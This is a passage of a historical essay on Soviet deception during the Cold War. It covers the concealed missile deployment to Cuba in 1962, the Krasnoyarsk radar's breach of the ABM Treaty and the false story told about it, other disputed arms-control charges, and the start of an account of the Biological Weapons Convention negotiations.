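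Trains took the troops to eight ports at night. They waited there without leave, letters or telephone calls while dockers loaded the ships. Tractors, harvesters and lorries stood on the top decks, where American aircraft could photograph them. Clark (2021), in *Soviet Deception and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, treats this genuine cargo as an essential part of the deception, because a false story needs some truth in it. Carpenters boarded up weapons on deck so that they looked like part of the ship, and metal sheets around the crates blocked infrared photography.

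The captains did not know their destination either, though accounts of their sealed orders differ. In Hansen's version, the captain and the troop commander received a large envelope containing a smaller one, which they could open only at set coordinates in the Atlantic and with a KGB officer present. Espionage History Archive's *Operation Anadyr* (2015), a translated Russian account, describes three packets that they opened after leaving Soviet waters, after the Turkish straits and after Gibraltar. Only ships from the Black Sea would take that route, so the practice may have varied by port.

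Ships leaving the Black Sea often declared Conakry, Guinea, as their destination and understated their cargo. Turkish pilots normally guided foreign ships through the straits, but the captains had orders to let no foreigner on board, so the crews lowered parcels of vodka and caviar to the pilots rather than let them aboard. For most of the 18 to 20 days at sea, the troops stayed below deck under heavy tarpaulins, in temperatures of about 50°C, and came up in small groups for a few minutes at night.

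American eavesdroppers noticed the false declarations. By late August the National Security Agency had counted 57 voyages to Cuba in little more than a month, and it knew that some ships had declared less cargo than they could carry. The Americans could tell that something unusual was going on, but the Soviet precautions kept them from learning what it was.

### Decoy convoys and a muddled cover story

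Major General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division in Cuba, gave his superiors a frank account of what happened after the ships arrived in *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (Statsenko, 1962). His advance party left Moscow posing as civil aviation specialists, a cover story that *Pravda* printed on 14 July. By then they had been in Havana for two days as agricultural specialists. Nobody had told them on the way that their cover had changed, and nobody had told the Soviet embassy in good time that they were coming. They waited at the airport for three hours. Their hosts later lodged them in buildings that ordinary Cubans knew belonged to the army.

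Statsenko organised the movement of the missiles much better. Crews unloaded them only at night, in blacked-out ports, and small convoys drove them inland between midnight and five in the morning. He set the departure times himself and did not announce them beforehand. As cover, the Cubans staged army exercises and road accidents with actors playing the injured. An hour or more before each convoy left, a column of heavy lorries set out along a decoy route. The Soviet crews wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders in memorised Spanish. Statsenko reports that by the time his survey ended, only 15 people in the Cuban army and leadership knew the purpose of the work.

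### How much went to Cuba

Arms had been reaching Cuba at about two shiploads a month. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, counts 125 voyages with military cargo between late July and the second half of October. Statsenko's division alone needed 35 ships, of which 24 had unloaded by 22 October. He records that the first missiles arrived on 9 September at Casilda, on the south coast. Hansen says they arrived a day earlier, at Mariel, near Havana.

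Estimates of the number of troops also differ. Hansen gives about 41,900 by late October, and *Operation Anadyr* (2024) gives more than 44,000. In the table, the planned missile totals come from Absher, and the totals for missiles that arrived come from Statsenko. The medium-range R-12, which NATO called the SS-4, had a range of about 2,000 kilometres, enough to reach Washington. The intermediate-range R-14, or SS-5, could fly considerably further.

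| | Planned | In Cuba by late October | What American intelligence knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet personnel | 50,874 | 41,900 to 44,000 | Estimated about 10,000 |
| Medium-range missiles | 36, for 24 launchers | 36, and 6 for training | Located five of the six launch sites |
| Intermediate-range missiles | 24, for 16 launchers | None | Located sites under construction |
| Warheads for medium-range missiles | Not stated | 36 | Saw none |
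| Short-range nuclear weapons | 80 cruise missiles; later also 12 rockets and 6 bombs | No agreed count | Saw no warheads |

### True reports from people the CIA distrusted

Soviet and Cuban intelligence also leaked the truth through people the CIA was unlikely to believe. Cuban exiles in Miami had been reporting missiles in caves and under concrete domes long before any arrived. According to a former Cuban intelligence officer cited by Hansen, the planners passed accurate details of the deployment to exile organisations and their newspapers. Cuban censors held back some 17,000 private letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, then released them all to Miami in late September.

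That officer was describing a success of his own service, and his was the only published account of its kind. Absher denies that the CIA ignored exiles and refugees, who in his view supplied some of its best reports. The CIA had good reason for doubt even without Havana's efforts. Clark puts the number of reports of Soviet missiles in Cuba before the crisis at about 3,500, and the CIA's director later estimated that six were accurate.

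The agency also hindered its own reporting. In May its director had told analysts to check reports against aerial photographs wherever possible, but they took this to mean that they could publish nothing about missiles that photographs had not confirmed. This misunderstanding probably did at least as much to delay accurate reports as the leaks did to discredit them.

### What Soviet officials told Washington

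At the end of August the Cubans proposed announcing the deployment to head off an American overreaction. Khrushchev insisted on secrecy until November, after the American congressional elections. Yesin defends the decision, arguing that the US Navy would otherwise have stopped the ships in the Atlantic. Statsenko, writing within weeks of the crisis, thought the missiles should have become operational only after an open agreement with Cuba.

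To keep the deployment secret, Soviet representatives had to lie or repeat lies that they believed. On 4 September Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the President's brother, that Khrushchev had instructed him to promise that there would be no ground-to-ground missiles or offensive weapons in Cuba. Over the next three days he assured two other American officials that Soviet aid was strictly defensive. As late as 13 October he told Chester Bowles of the State Department that Moscow did not intend to send offensive weapons. Dobrynin later maintained that Moscow had not told him about the missiles. This is plausible, because few people knew about them and Soviet diplomats usually learned little about military matters.

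On 11 September TASS, the state news agency, announced that the Soviet Union neither needed nor intended to introduce offensive nuclear weapons into Cuba. By then the first missiles had been on the island for two or three days. TASS published what the government gave it, and Khrushchev knew that the statement was misleading at best.

Georgi Bolshakov, a military intelligence officer in Washington, carried private messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedys. In July he asked that American aircraft stop flying over Soviet ships, for the sake of better relations. Hansen interprets the request as an attempt to delay discovery. In mid-September Khrushchev met Bolshakov on the Black Sea coast and told him to assure the President that no missile capable of reaching the United States would go to Cuba. Mikoyan, who was also there, added that only anti-aircraft missiles were going. He knew this was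 false because he had argued against the plan in May. There is no evidence that Bolshakov knew, and he would have been more convincing if he believed the message.

Absher dates Bolshakov's delivery of the message to 6 October, and Hansen dates it to the 17th. The earlier date fits better with a conversation in mid-September. By the 17th, Kennedy had seen photographs of the missile sites, so the message could no longer have fooled him. Theodore Sorensen, his special counsel, recalled that Kennedy had come to rely on Bolshakov for direct word from Khrushchev and felt personally deceived.

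Gromyko met Kennedy for two hours on 18 October. He said the sole purpose of Soviet aid was to help Cuba defend itself and develop its peaceful economy. Gromyko certainly knew about the missiles, since he had warned Khrushchev about the likely American reaction. Kennedy knew too, but kept quiet until he told the world on 22 October.

The two governments used "defensive" differently. Soviet officials classified a weapon by its purpose, so a missile that deterred an American invasion was defensive, whatever it could hit. Khrushchev told Kennedy during the crisis that he had installed the missiles only to defend Cuba. Kennedy classified weapons by what they could do, and on 4 September he had said publicly that "offensive ground-to-ground missiles" in Cuba would raise the gravest issues, so Moscow knew what he meant by "offensive".

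If Yesin is right that Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba, Gromyko's statement was arguably true in the Soviet sense, though he chose it to mislead. Absher thinks Khrushchev mainly wanted to catch up with the United States in missiles, which would make the statement false in any sense. The assurances that Dobrynin and Bolshakov delivered were false whatever the missiles were for, because they ruled out ground-to-ground missiles and any that could reach the United States.

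### The September estimate and McCone's dissent

On 19 September the American intelligence agencies approved a special estimate, SNIE 85-3-62, on the Soviet build-up in Cuba. They acknowledged that missiles there would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but judged that deploying them would be incompatible with Soviet practice and carry far greater risks than Moscow had accepted before. They thought a submarine base more likely.

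John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, had been arguing since 10 August that the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba. The Soviets were installing SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles around the island. These weren't protecting airfields, so McCone concluded that they were there to keep American aircraft from seeing something. He had no direct evidence. He left to get married in late August and kept arguing his case by cable from his honeymoon in France.

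Just before the estimate went out, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted it, told his staff about McCone's view and asked everyone in the room for an opinion. Absher was there and remembers nobody supporting McCone. Kent later explained that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake". His staff, like Gromyko and Mikoyan, had judged the American reaction correctly, but they wrongly assumed that Khrushchev would judge it correctly too.

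Soviet practice also differed somewhat from what they thought. According to Yesin, the Soviet Union secretly stationed medium-range nuclear missiles, with 12 launchers, in East Germany for six months in 1959. This was much less of a gamble than Cuba because a large Soviet army was already in East Germany, but it shows that Khrushchev had tried a secret deployment abroad before.

McCone was right, but his reasoning is hard to turn into a method. He inferred a deployment from what the Soviet Union seemed to need, and American analysts had used similar reasoning when they predicted hundreds of missiles that the Soviets never built. His best contribution was to treat the question as open and keep asking for photographs.

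### Thirty-nine days without photographs

After a flight on 5 September, no U-2 spy plane crossed the interior of Cuba until 14 October. A Taiwanese U-2 was lost over mainland China on 8 September, and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, feared a similar loss over Cuba while the United Nations was meeting and an election was approaching. They allowed only flights off the coast, and bad weather cancelled some of those. Without being fired, the SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba therefore helped keep U-2s away from the interior, as McCone suspected they were meant to.

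Kent's office did not realize how little had been photographed. When its analysts reviewed five agents' reports that pointed to missiles, the CIA's missile expert assured them that all the sites had been checked against aerial photographs, but no photographs from the relevant weeks existed. Absher recalls that he and his colleagues assumed the U-2 had been flying and finding nothing.

Good information was arriving, but most of it too late for the estimate of 19 September. A refugee had seen long trailers in Havana on the night of 12 September. He drew the tail fins of the object they carried and picked out an R-12 from a set of photographs, but the CIA did not circulate his report until 27 September. An agent in western Cuba sent a letter in secret writing about a closed area where "very secret and important work" was under way, and named the four towns around it. The CIA circulated that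 report on 18 September, the day before the estimate.

When McCone came back and saw a map of the recent flights, he demanded new ones over the interior. Planners aimed the first at the area between the four towns. On 14 October Major Richard Heyser flew over it and took 928 photographs in six minutes. Analysts identified a missile site the next day. Missile manuals photographed in Moscow by Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also helped them tell Kennedy how soon each site would be ready.

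In February 1963 the President's board of intelligence advisers called the deployment a near-total surprise, but its ten-page report did not mention Soviet deception. Hansen thinks analysts trained to recognize deception could have found the missiles long before 14 October. Such training might have led them to take the refugee reports more seriously, but it would not have changed the decision by Rusk and Bundy that caused the shortage of photographs.

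### Why the launch sites were so easy to see

Statsenko surveyed the island by helicopter in July and, according to Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink*, immediately thought there were too few palm trees for cover. He later measured the groves and found about 50 trees per hectare, with crowns covering a sixteenth of the ground. The camouflage nets suited Russian forests but stood out against tropical leaves. Heavy rain ruled out dugouts, so the men lived in rows of tents. Statsenko proposed hillier areas with better cover, but his superiors refused twice, once because the areas did not match the General Staff's directive and once because they lay under an international air route.

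An R-12 battery had to set out its equipment in a straight line. Yesin explains that American analysts recognised the arrangement because U-2s had photographed missile units in the Soviet Union before 1960. He also blames haste, since Moscow wanted the medium-range missiles ready by 1 November and the crews worked 16 to 18 hours a day in the rain.

Heitchue explains the lack of camouflage more simply. Soviet troops did not camouflage missile sites at home, and hardly anyone thought of doing so in Cuba. Hansen agrees that they did not try to hide the missiles from the air until after Kennedy's speech. Statsenko says that his men took precautions throughout, but he was defending his own command. He also wrongly believed that the Americans had seen only a general outline in the high-altitude pictures and had not confirmed the presence of missile troops until after 22 October. He recommended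 research into invisible rays that could fog a camera's film.

Secrecy was partly to blame, because it kept out the people who could have corrected the plan. Nobody checked beforehand what frequency Cuban power stations ran at. It was 60 hertz, which the missile units' equipment could not use. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* lists blown fuses, corrosion and failing generators among the troops' complaints about the climate. It also quotes the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who call the operation "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble". Heitchue, by contrast, thinks the Soviets executed it brilliantly apart from one fatal flaw. His praise fits the voyages and the night convoys, but the historians are right about how the sites were chosen and built.

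Soviet air defences might have stopped Heyser's flight. Statsenko records that they were ready by 1 October but were not allowed to switch on their radars until 26 October, for reasons he did not know. The next day they shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

### What the Americans did not find

American intelligence missed one of the six medium-range launch sites, according to Yesin, so an air strike would have left some missiles able to fire. It also underestimated the Soviet garrison by a factor of about four. Analysts never saw any nuclear warheads in Cuba, although photo interpreters found what looked like storage bunkers for them.

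Washington also did not know how many nuclear weapons Soviet forces in Cuba had to use against an invasion. The original plan included 80 short-range cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. On 7 September, after Kennedy's first public warning, Khrushchev added nuclear warheads for 12 Luna battlefield rockets and six bombs for light aircraft. In July he had told General Issa Pliyev, his commander in Cuba, that he could use such weapons on his own authority if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow. Khrushchev withdrew that permission only on 22 October, hours before Kennedy's speech.

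Absher believes that American bombing and an invasion were two or three days away when Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. The landing force expected about 10,000 Soviet troops but would have met some 42,000, armed with battlefield nuclear weapons that could have destroyed it on the beaches. Khrushchev wanted to deter an invasion, but these weapons could not do so because the Americans did not know about them.

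## The Krasnoyarsk radar: a violation in plain view

Around 1981 the Soviet Union began building a large radar north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The radar broke the ABM Treaty, whereas the deployment in Cuba had broken no arms control treaty. The Cuban deployment had also depended on nobody seeing the missiles too early, but the radar's receiver building was 86 metres high, and American satellites were bound to find it. Moscow therefore lied about what the radar was for.

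### What the treaty said about radars

Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. Nitze and Timbie explain why in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz. Large radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, as both governments recognised in 1972. As long as neither built them inland, each would have years of warning before the other could defend its whole country.

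The concern was that an inland radar could do battle management, which means following incoming warheads towards their targets and directing interceptors at them.

The negotiators allowed an exception in an agreed statement attached to the treaty. Either side could put a large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, anywhere if its purpose was to track objects in space or check compliance with treaties.

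The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Its antennas pointed north-east, across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which instructed American negotiators in 1988. An early-warning radar with that location and orientation broke both parts of the rule, so the Soviet case depended entirely on the exception for space tracking.

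### A cheaper way to close a gap

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the radar to a plan the Soviet government approved in September 1979. The country's early-warning radars left a gap in the north-east, through which missiles from American submarines in the Pacific could arrive. One new radar near the town of Yeniseysk would close the gap.

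Building at a legal site would have been much harder. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) gives the example of Norilsk, in the far north, which had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. It also quotes Savel'yev and Detinov, the insiders who described the Big Five. They say there was much internal debate before the Defence Minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff settled it in favour of the inland site, mainly because it was cheaper. They add that nobody foresaw the political trouble that would follow.

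Soviet officials foresaw a conflict with the treaty and, Podvig writes, hoped to avoid it by classifying the radar as a space-tracking one. The violation was therefore deliberate, but they committed it to save money on a warning system. There is no good evidence that they wanted the radar for a forbidden missile defence.

The Soviet Union may not have needed the radar. Podvig argues that the gap in radar coverage was never serious, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were Trident I's on submarines in the Pacific, which were unsuited to a disarming first strike. Soviet planners in 1979 could reasonably have expected the Americans to build more accurate submarine missiles later. Even so, the radar was a poor reason to put the treaty at risk.

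### Why the space-tracking story failed

The United States first identified the radar by satellite in July 1983. Photo interpreters compared it with similar sites and concluded that it had been under construction for two to two and a half years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* blamed the late discovery on cloud and the long Arctic night. The Americans had lost part of the warning time the treaty was supposed to give them, but they still found the radar years before it could operate.

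Moscow's explanation contained some truth, since the radar would certainly have tracked objects in space as well as missiles. American analysts rejected it because the design made little sense if space tracking was the main purpose. Their reasons were these:

- The antennas leaned back by 20 degrees, like those of the other new Soviet early-warning radars. This suits a radar that watches the horizon for approaching warheads. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) points out that the older Soviet satellite-tracking radars used antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees in combination, to cover the whole sky.
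- The radar closely resembled others, such as the one at Pechora, that the Soviet side had itself described as early-warning radars.
- It could not follow spacecraft from existing Soviet launch sites as they entered orbit or landed, and it would only occasionally see satellites in higher orbits. Other Soviet radars did this work better.
- It faced exactly the direction in which the early-warning network had its gap.

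Soviet representatives replied that the radar's beam could point at a different angle from the antenna face. The Americans answered that this did not change what the antenna was best suited for. The building's position, direction and tilt were visible from orbit, and they were enough to discredit the cover story without a spy inside the Soviet government.

### What Washington said and what its analysts thought

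President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan for a nationwide missile defence, in March 1983, four months before the satellite found the radar. The ABM Treaty was an obstacle to that plan, so the discovery was useful to officials who wanted to be free of the treaty. In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a public report on Soviet compliance in which the radar was the most serious item. Two more reports followed in 1985. By contrast, Western governments later raised the biological weapons programme mainly in private.

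The charge that the radar broke the treaty was correct, but the administration's suggestions about why Moscow was building it were much weaker. Richard Perle, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, said radars of this kind "constitute the foundation for any system of territorial defense". In early 1985 the Los Angeles Times said the radar could act as "battle manager" for missile defences across much of Soviet Asia.

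The government's own photo interpreters had already reached a different view in January 1984, when they assessed the radar as an early-warning one. According to *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985), a classified 1984 CIA report also concluded that it was not an ABM radar. It had one face, whereas Soviet ABM radars had four, and it would operate at a frequency that nuclear explosions could easily disrupt.

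*The Krasnoyarsk Radar*, a 1986 CIA report, described the radar in its subtitle as closing the final gap in early-warning coverage. Hoffman dates the report to 19 June and says it correctly attributed the choice of an inland site to transport needs and the wish to save money. The CIA did not declassify it until 2000.

Some information about the radar was public. The Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* said in 1986 that the radar closed the last gap in early warning. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported what two CIA officials had told Congress. Lawrence Gershwin said that the radar could pass tracking data to a missile defence, but that this did not mean Moscow intended to build a nationwide one. Robert Gates said that analysts disagreed about how suitable the radar was for battle management.

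Administration officials therefore misled mostly by emphasis. Their statement that the radar might support a missile defence was defensible, but they repeated it far more often than the more likely explanation. As late as 1988, American negotiators had instructions to say that Soviet activities taken together suggested preparations for a nationwide defence. Twenty senators went further that year and told Reagan that the radar was probably meant for battle management. They argued that its inland position gave up at least six minutes of warning, which no sensible designer of a warning radar would accept. The objection was reasonable, but the high cost of building in the far north was enough to explain the inland site.

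The exaggeration was also unnecessary. Article VI(b) prohibited inland early-warning radars, so the harmless explanation was enough to prove the violation.

### Soviet counter-charges

Soviet officials at first responded by complaining about two new American radars in Texas and Georgia, whose beams swept across much of the United States. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* calls this argument weak because both radars were on the edge of the country, where the treaty allowed them.

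The Soviets had a better case over Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, where the United States was replacing old early-warning radars with large phased-array ones. Neither place is on the edge of American territory. The Americans replied that they were modernising radars that predated the treaty. Article VI(b) covered only radars deployed "in the future", so the dispute was over whether a replacement with a different design counted as a new radar. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about that, but not about whether Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty once they accepted that it was an early-warning radar. The Americans had also never disguised what Thule and Fylingdales were for.

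The counter-charge was more useful to Moscow as a bargaining position. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987) records that the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, suggested that each side accept the other's disputed radars. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, refused.

### An admission inside the Central Committee

On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, wrote a note for his superiors about a speech in which Gates had accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. Katayev (1986) conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced inward to cover the missile threat from the north-east. He added that Soviet officials had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for monitoring space, and that the Americans disputed this.

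In early September 1987 Velikhov obtained permission for three Democratic congressmen, with staff and two outside scientists, to visit the site. They spent four hours there and took about 1,000 photographs without interference. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that the buildings were shoddy, at least two years from completion, and unprotected against nuclear blast. The visitors' hosts repeated the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking satellites.

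The visitors rightly concluded that the radar was unlikely to be used to manage a missile defence. They also said that it did not violate the treaty "at this time", apparently because it was unfinished. This was a mistake, as Nitze explained when Velikhov made a similar point to him that year. The limits on radars were meant to give each side early notice that the other was preparing to break out of the treaty, and there would be no such notice if a radar became a violation only when it was switched on.

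The visit was a real concession, and the State Department called it a small but welcome step. But Moscow let Americans photograph the inside of the building while lying about its purpose. The visit disproved the more alarming American claims but did not end the Soviet violation.

### The ministers' memo

On 23 October 1987 Gorbachev told Shultz that construction of the radar would stop for a year. Shultz answered that only dismantling it would be enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to October 1988, but American officials were already discussing the halt in the summer of 1988, so the earlier date must be right.

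A month after Gorbachev's offer, the heads of the Big Five institutions proposed what to ask for in return. The signatories of their proposal, dated 21 November 1987 and published by the National Security Archive as *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, included Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and KGB head Viktor Chebrikov. They suggested extending the halt if the United States took similar measures over its radar in Britain and agreed to talks. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

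Moscow had wanted that promise for some time, because it would have kept SDI within the treaty's limits. Nazarkin, a Soviet negotiator, recalls that his side first asked for 15 to 20 years and came down to ten at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. So the ministers were offering to correct a treaty violation in exchange for an American promise to stay in the treaty.

In the memo, the ministers never say outright that the radar was illegal, and they put the word "violations" in quotation marks. But they call "all other" American accusations biased and untrue, so they evidently did not think they could say the same about the accusation over the radar.

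### The bargaining of 1988

The treaty was due for its five-yearly review in 1988, and Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to call the radar a "material breach". Under the law of treaties, a material breach is the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose, and it would have entitled the United States to suspend all or part of the treaty. *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a July briefing by Powell, the national security adviser, reported that most agencies thought the radar met the definition. But no agency had proposed suspending any of the treaty, and declaring a breach without acting on it might look weak.

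The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the declaration. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, they argued that the Soviet Union could build a national defence relatively quickly if the treaty collapsed, while the United States had no forbidden project ready to start. The Pentagon and the CIA worried that, while the empty buildings stood, the Soviets could quickly equip them. Reagan compromised by pressing the issue at the review and ordering a study of possible responses.

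The review closed in Geneva at the end of August without agreement. The Americans said new nuclear arms treaties would be impossible while the radar stood. The Soviets still wanted something in return for removing it.

Much of the argument was now over which parts of the installation the Soviets had to remove. Moscow had offered to remove the equipment, and in mid-September Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research, which would have preserved the buildings and some of the cover story. Nitze and Timbie, writing later that month, wanted the Soviets to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them. Otherwise the Soviet Union would keep a head start on any future radar at the site, which was what the rule was meant to prevent. They were willing to leave the power supply and some support buildings, and did not mind if the Soviets then used the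 site for something else.

After two years of bargaining that gained Moscow nothing, Shevardnadze gave way in September 1989. At a meeting in Wyoming, he told James Baker, Shultz's successor, that the facility was an early-warning radar and that its location had been chosen for convenience and to save money. He said the Soviet Union would dismantle it and asked for nothing in exchange.

### Did the leadership learn the truth late?

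On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, was an open violation of the ABM Treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about the station and had taken four years to sort the matter out.

The four years in Shevardnadze's claim were roughly his whole time as Foreign Minister. He may well have known little when he took over in July 1985, since the military told Soviet diplomats very little. But his claim is hard to believe for the later years. Katayev had put the violation in writing by the end of 1986, and Hoffman calls the claim dubious because Shevardnadze himself signed the November 1987 memo.

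The memo also accurately stated the American case that this was an early-warning radar in the country's interior, facing inward. Shevardnadze could have checked the location and direction on a map. The military could have hidden only the radar's real purpose from him, and the Americans had been explaining that to his ministry for years.

The claim also does not fit with who made the original decision. Ustinov was both Defence Minister and a member of the Politburo, so at least one of the country's top leaders knew from the start. The wish to get something in return for giving up the radar better explains the delay after 1987. Shevardnadze's version let him blame the previous leadership for the violation and leave out his own part in defending it.

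### The other nuclear charges

The radar was one of many alleged violations. Reagan's first report covered seven issues, and the December 1985 report contained nine allegations, some about chemical and toxin weapons. The other main nuclear charges were weaker.

Several alleged violations depended on telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios back during a test flight. Each side listened to the other's telemetry to learn what its missiles could do, and the 1979 SALT treaty prohibited encryption that impeded verification. The Soviet Union encrypted much of its telemetry. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, from a conservative think tank that wanted a tougher policy, says that more than 90 percent was encrypted in tests of one new missile, the SS-25. The treaty's wording was loose enough for the two sides to argue about whether this encryption was illegal.

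Encryption also made it harder to settle a second charge, that the SS-25 broke the 1979 treaty's limit of one new type of intercontinental missile for each side. Moscow used its allowance for the SS-24 and described the SS-25 as a modification of the older SS-13. American officials told Kaplan that the Soviets had at the very least exploited a loophole, but the White House report called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous". The report also said Moscow had probably deployed a banned mobile missile, the SS-16. Intelligence officials told Kaplan that the missile's test programme had failed and that nobody had tested it for ten years.

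The administration also accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which was critical of Reagan's arms policy, judged in March 1984 that the evidence for this charge and the one about the SS-16 was "shaky at best". The charge about test yields weakened further as seismologists learned that seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock under Nevada. Formulas based on Nevada had therefore overestimated the size of Soviet explosions.

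The Americans later objected to two ABM radars that the Soviets had moved from the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan to an electronics plant at Gomel, in Belarus, arguing that building a base for one of them amounted to illegal deployment. The Soviets let American officials visit in December 1987, and destroyed the radar parts when the officials remained dissatisfied. Of all these disputes, only Krasnoyarsk ended with a Soviet admission.

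None of this had done the United States much military harm. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was one of the sternest critics of Soviet compliance, said in 1985 that American security had not yet suffered.

### Velikhov's tours and the closed door at Sary Shagan

The visit to Krasnoyarsk was one of several Velikhov arranged to show foreigners secret military sites. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, monitor nuclear tests from inside the Soviet Union. That July the group's scientists began setting up seismic instruments near the Semipalatinsk test site. Gorbachev had suspended testing, and the project was meant to show that outsiders could verify a ban.

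The military opposed the project and obtained a condition that the instruments be switched off if testing resumed. The Central Committee told its propaganda department to make use of the visit. The data could still be genuine, but the instruments would be off once there were tests to detect.

In February 1987, Velikhov unsuccessfully proposed opening the Sary Shagan range, where the Pentagon claimed that lasers could attack satellites. He wrote in *Reference note* that the equipment only tracked satellites, as Moscow had said publicly, so a visit would expose an American lie. He reported that the Foreign Ministry was in favour, the commander of air defence was against, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Chief of the General Staff, was half in favour and half against.

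The Central Committee staff disagreed in a note that the National Security Archive published as *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*. They wrote that one laser device looked like "a museum item", and that visitors would conclude either that the Soviet Union was extremely backward or that it was hiding its modern equipment elsewhere on the range. They also asked why Moscow should prove that it had no means of countering SDI. Like Khrushchev with his few missiles, they saw some value in leaving the Americans uncertain.

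The documents show that the Soviets had more to hide at Sary Shagan than how far behind their technology was, though Hoffman writes that this was the only thing. *About the proposal of comrade Y. P Velikhov* (1987), the decision of 12 February published by the National Security Archive, notes that visitors would also see parts of Moscow's missile defence and a new anti-aircraft system. It mentions plans for an experimental anti-satellite module by 1991. The staff note adds that a specialist would recognise one of the old lasers as a device for developing weapons guidance, so the public claim that the site only tracked satellites was not quite true.

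Velikhov got his way two years later, in July 1989. He took American scientists aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea to test whether radiation detectors could find a nuclear warhead, then to a plutonium complex in the Urals, and on 8 July to Sary Shagan. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the group, saw lasers comparable to industrial models sold in the West and a computer made of transistor boards wired together. His hosts told him they had tried to bounce a beam off a satellite but had never succeeded.

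## Biopreparat: a weapons programme inside the Biological Weapons Convention

At Krasnoyarsk, Soviet officials lied about the purpose of a building that American satellites had photographed. They also lied about the purpose of their biological weapons laboratories, where satellites were much less help, and that lie lasted for almost two decades.

The programme was much older than the treaty it broke, and Zilinskas traces it to a secret decree of 1928. By the late 1960s it was small and unproductive. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, and Soviet biology had not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false ideas about heredity Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed on the country's scientists. In 1971 Soviet diplomats agreed to ban biological weapons, and at about the same time the leadership in Moscow decided to greatly expand its work on them.

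### What the negotiators took out of the British draft

Britain had already given up its own biological weapons when it proposed the treaty. Earlier talks had covered biological and chemical weapons together and made no progress. On 10 July 1969 the minister Fred Mulley told Parliament that he had submitted a draft in Geneva banning the use, production and possession of biological weapons (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*). That November President Nixon ended the American offensive programme without waiting for a treaty, and endorsed the aims of the British draft.

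Leitenberg (2014) told a congressional committee, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that American and Soviet negotiators later removed two key provisions from the British draft: a ban on research, and on-site verification. But the draft had only a procedure for investigating complaints. An official of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) wrote to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, that Britain did not claim to be providing a verification system and did not think one was possible. Under the draft, the UN Secretary-General would investigate any state's complaint that it had been attacked with biological weapons, and no government could veto this. A complaint about secret production would go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The official admitted that even without a veto, the evidence might be gone before the investigators arrived.

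He still preferred an unverified ban to none. He could not imagine the United States and the Soviet Union using biological weapons on each other, because they had "far more effective ways of committing suicide". He worried about countries without nuclear weapons, which might want a "poor man's bomb".

Moscow at first opposed a separate biological treaty, but submitted its own version in March 1971. On 5 August the Soviet and American delegations presented identical texts, according to a 2021 United Nations note by Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law. That November a British minister told Parliament that the final text came directly from the Soviet version, and that the main British provisions missing from it were the express ban on use and the Secretary-General's investigations (Hansard, 1971). Sweden and others had asked for stronger checks, but neither Washington nor Moscow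 wanted them. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, explain that the Americans had already decided to disarm whatever others did, and knew that negotiating inspections would take a long time.

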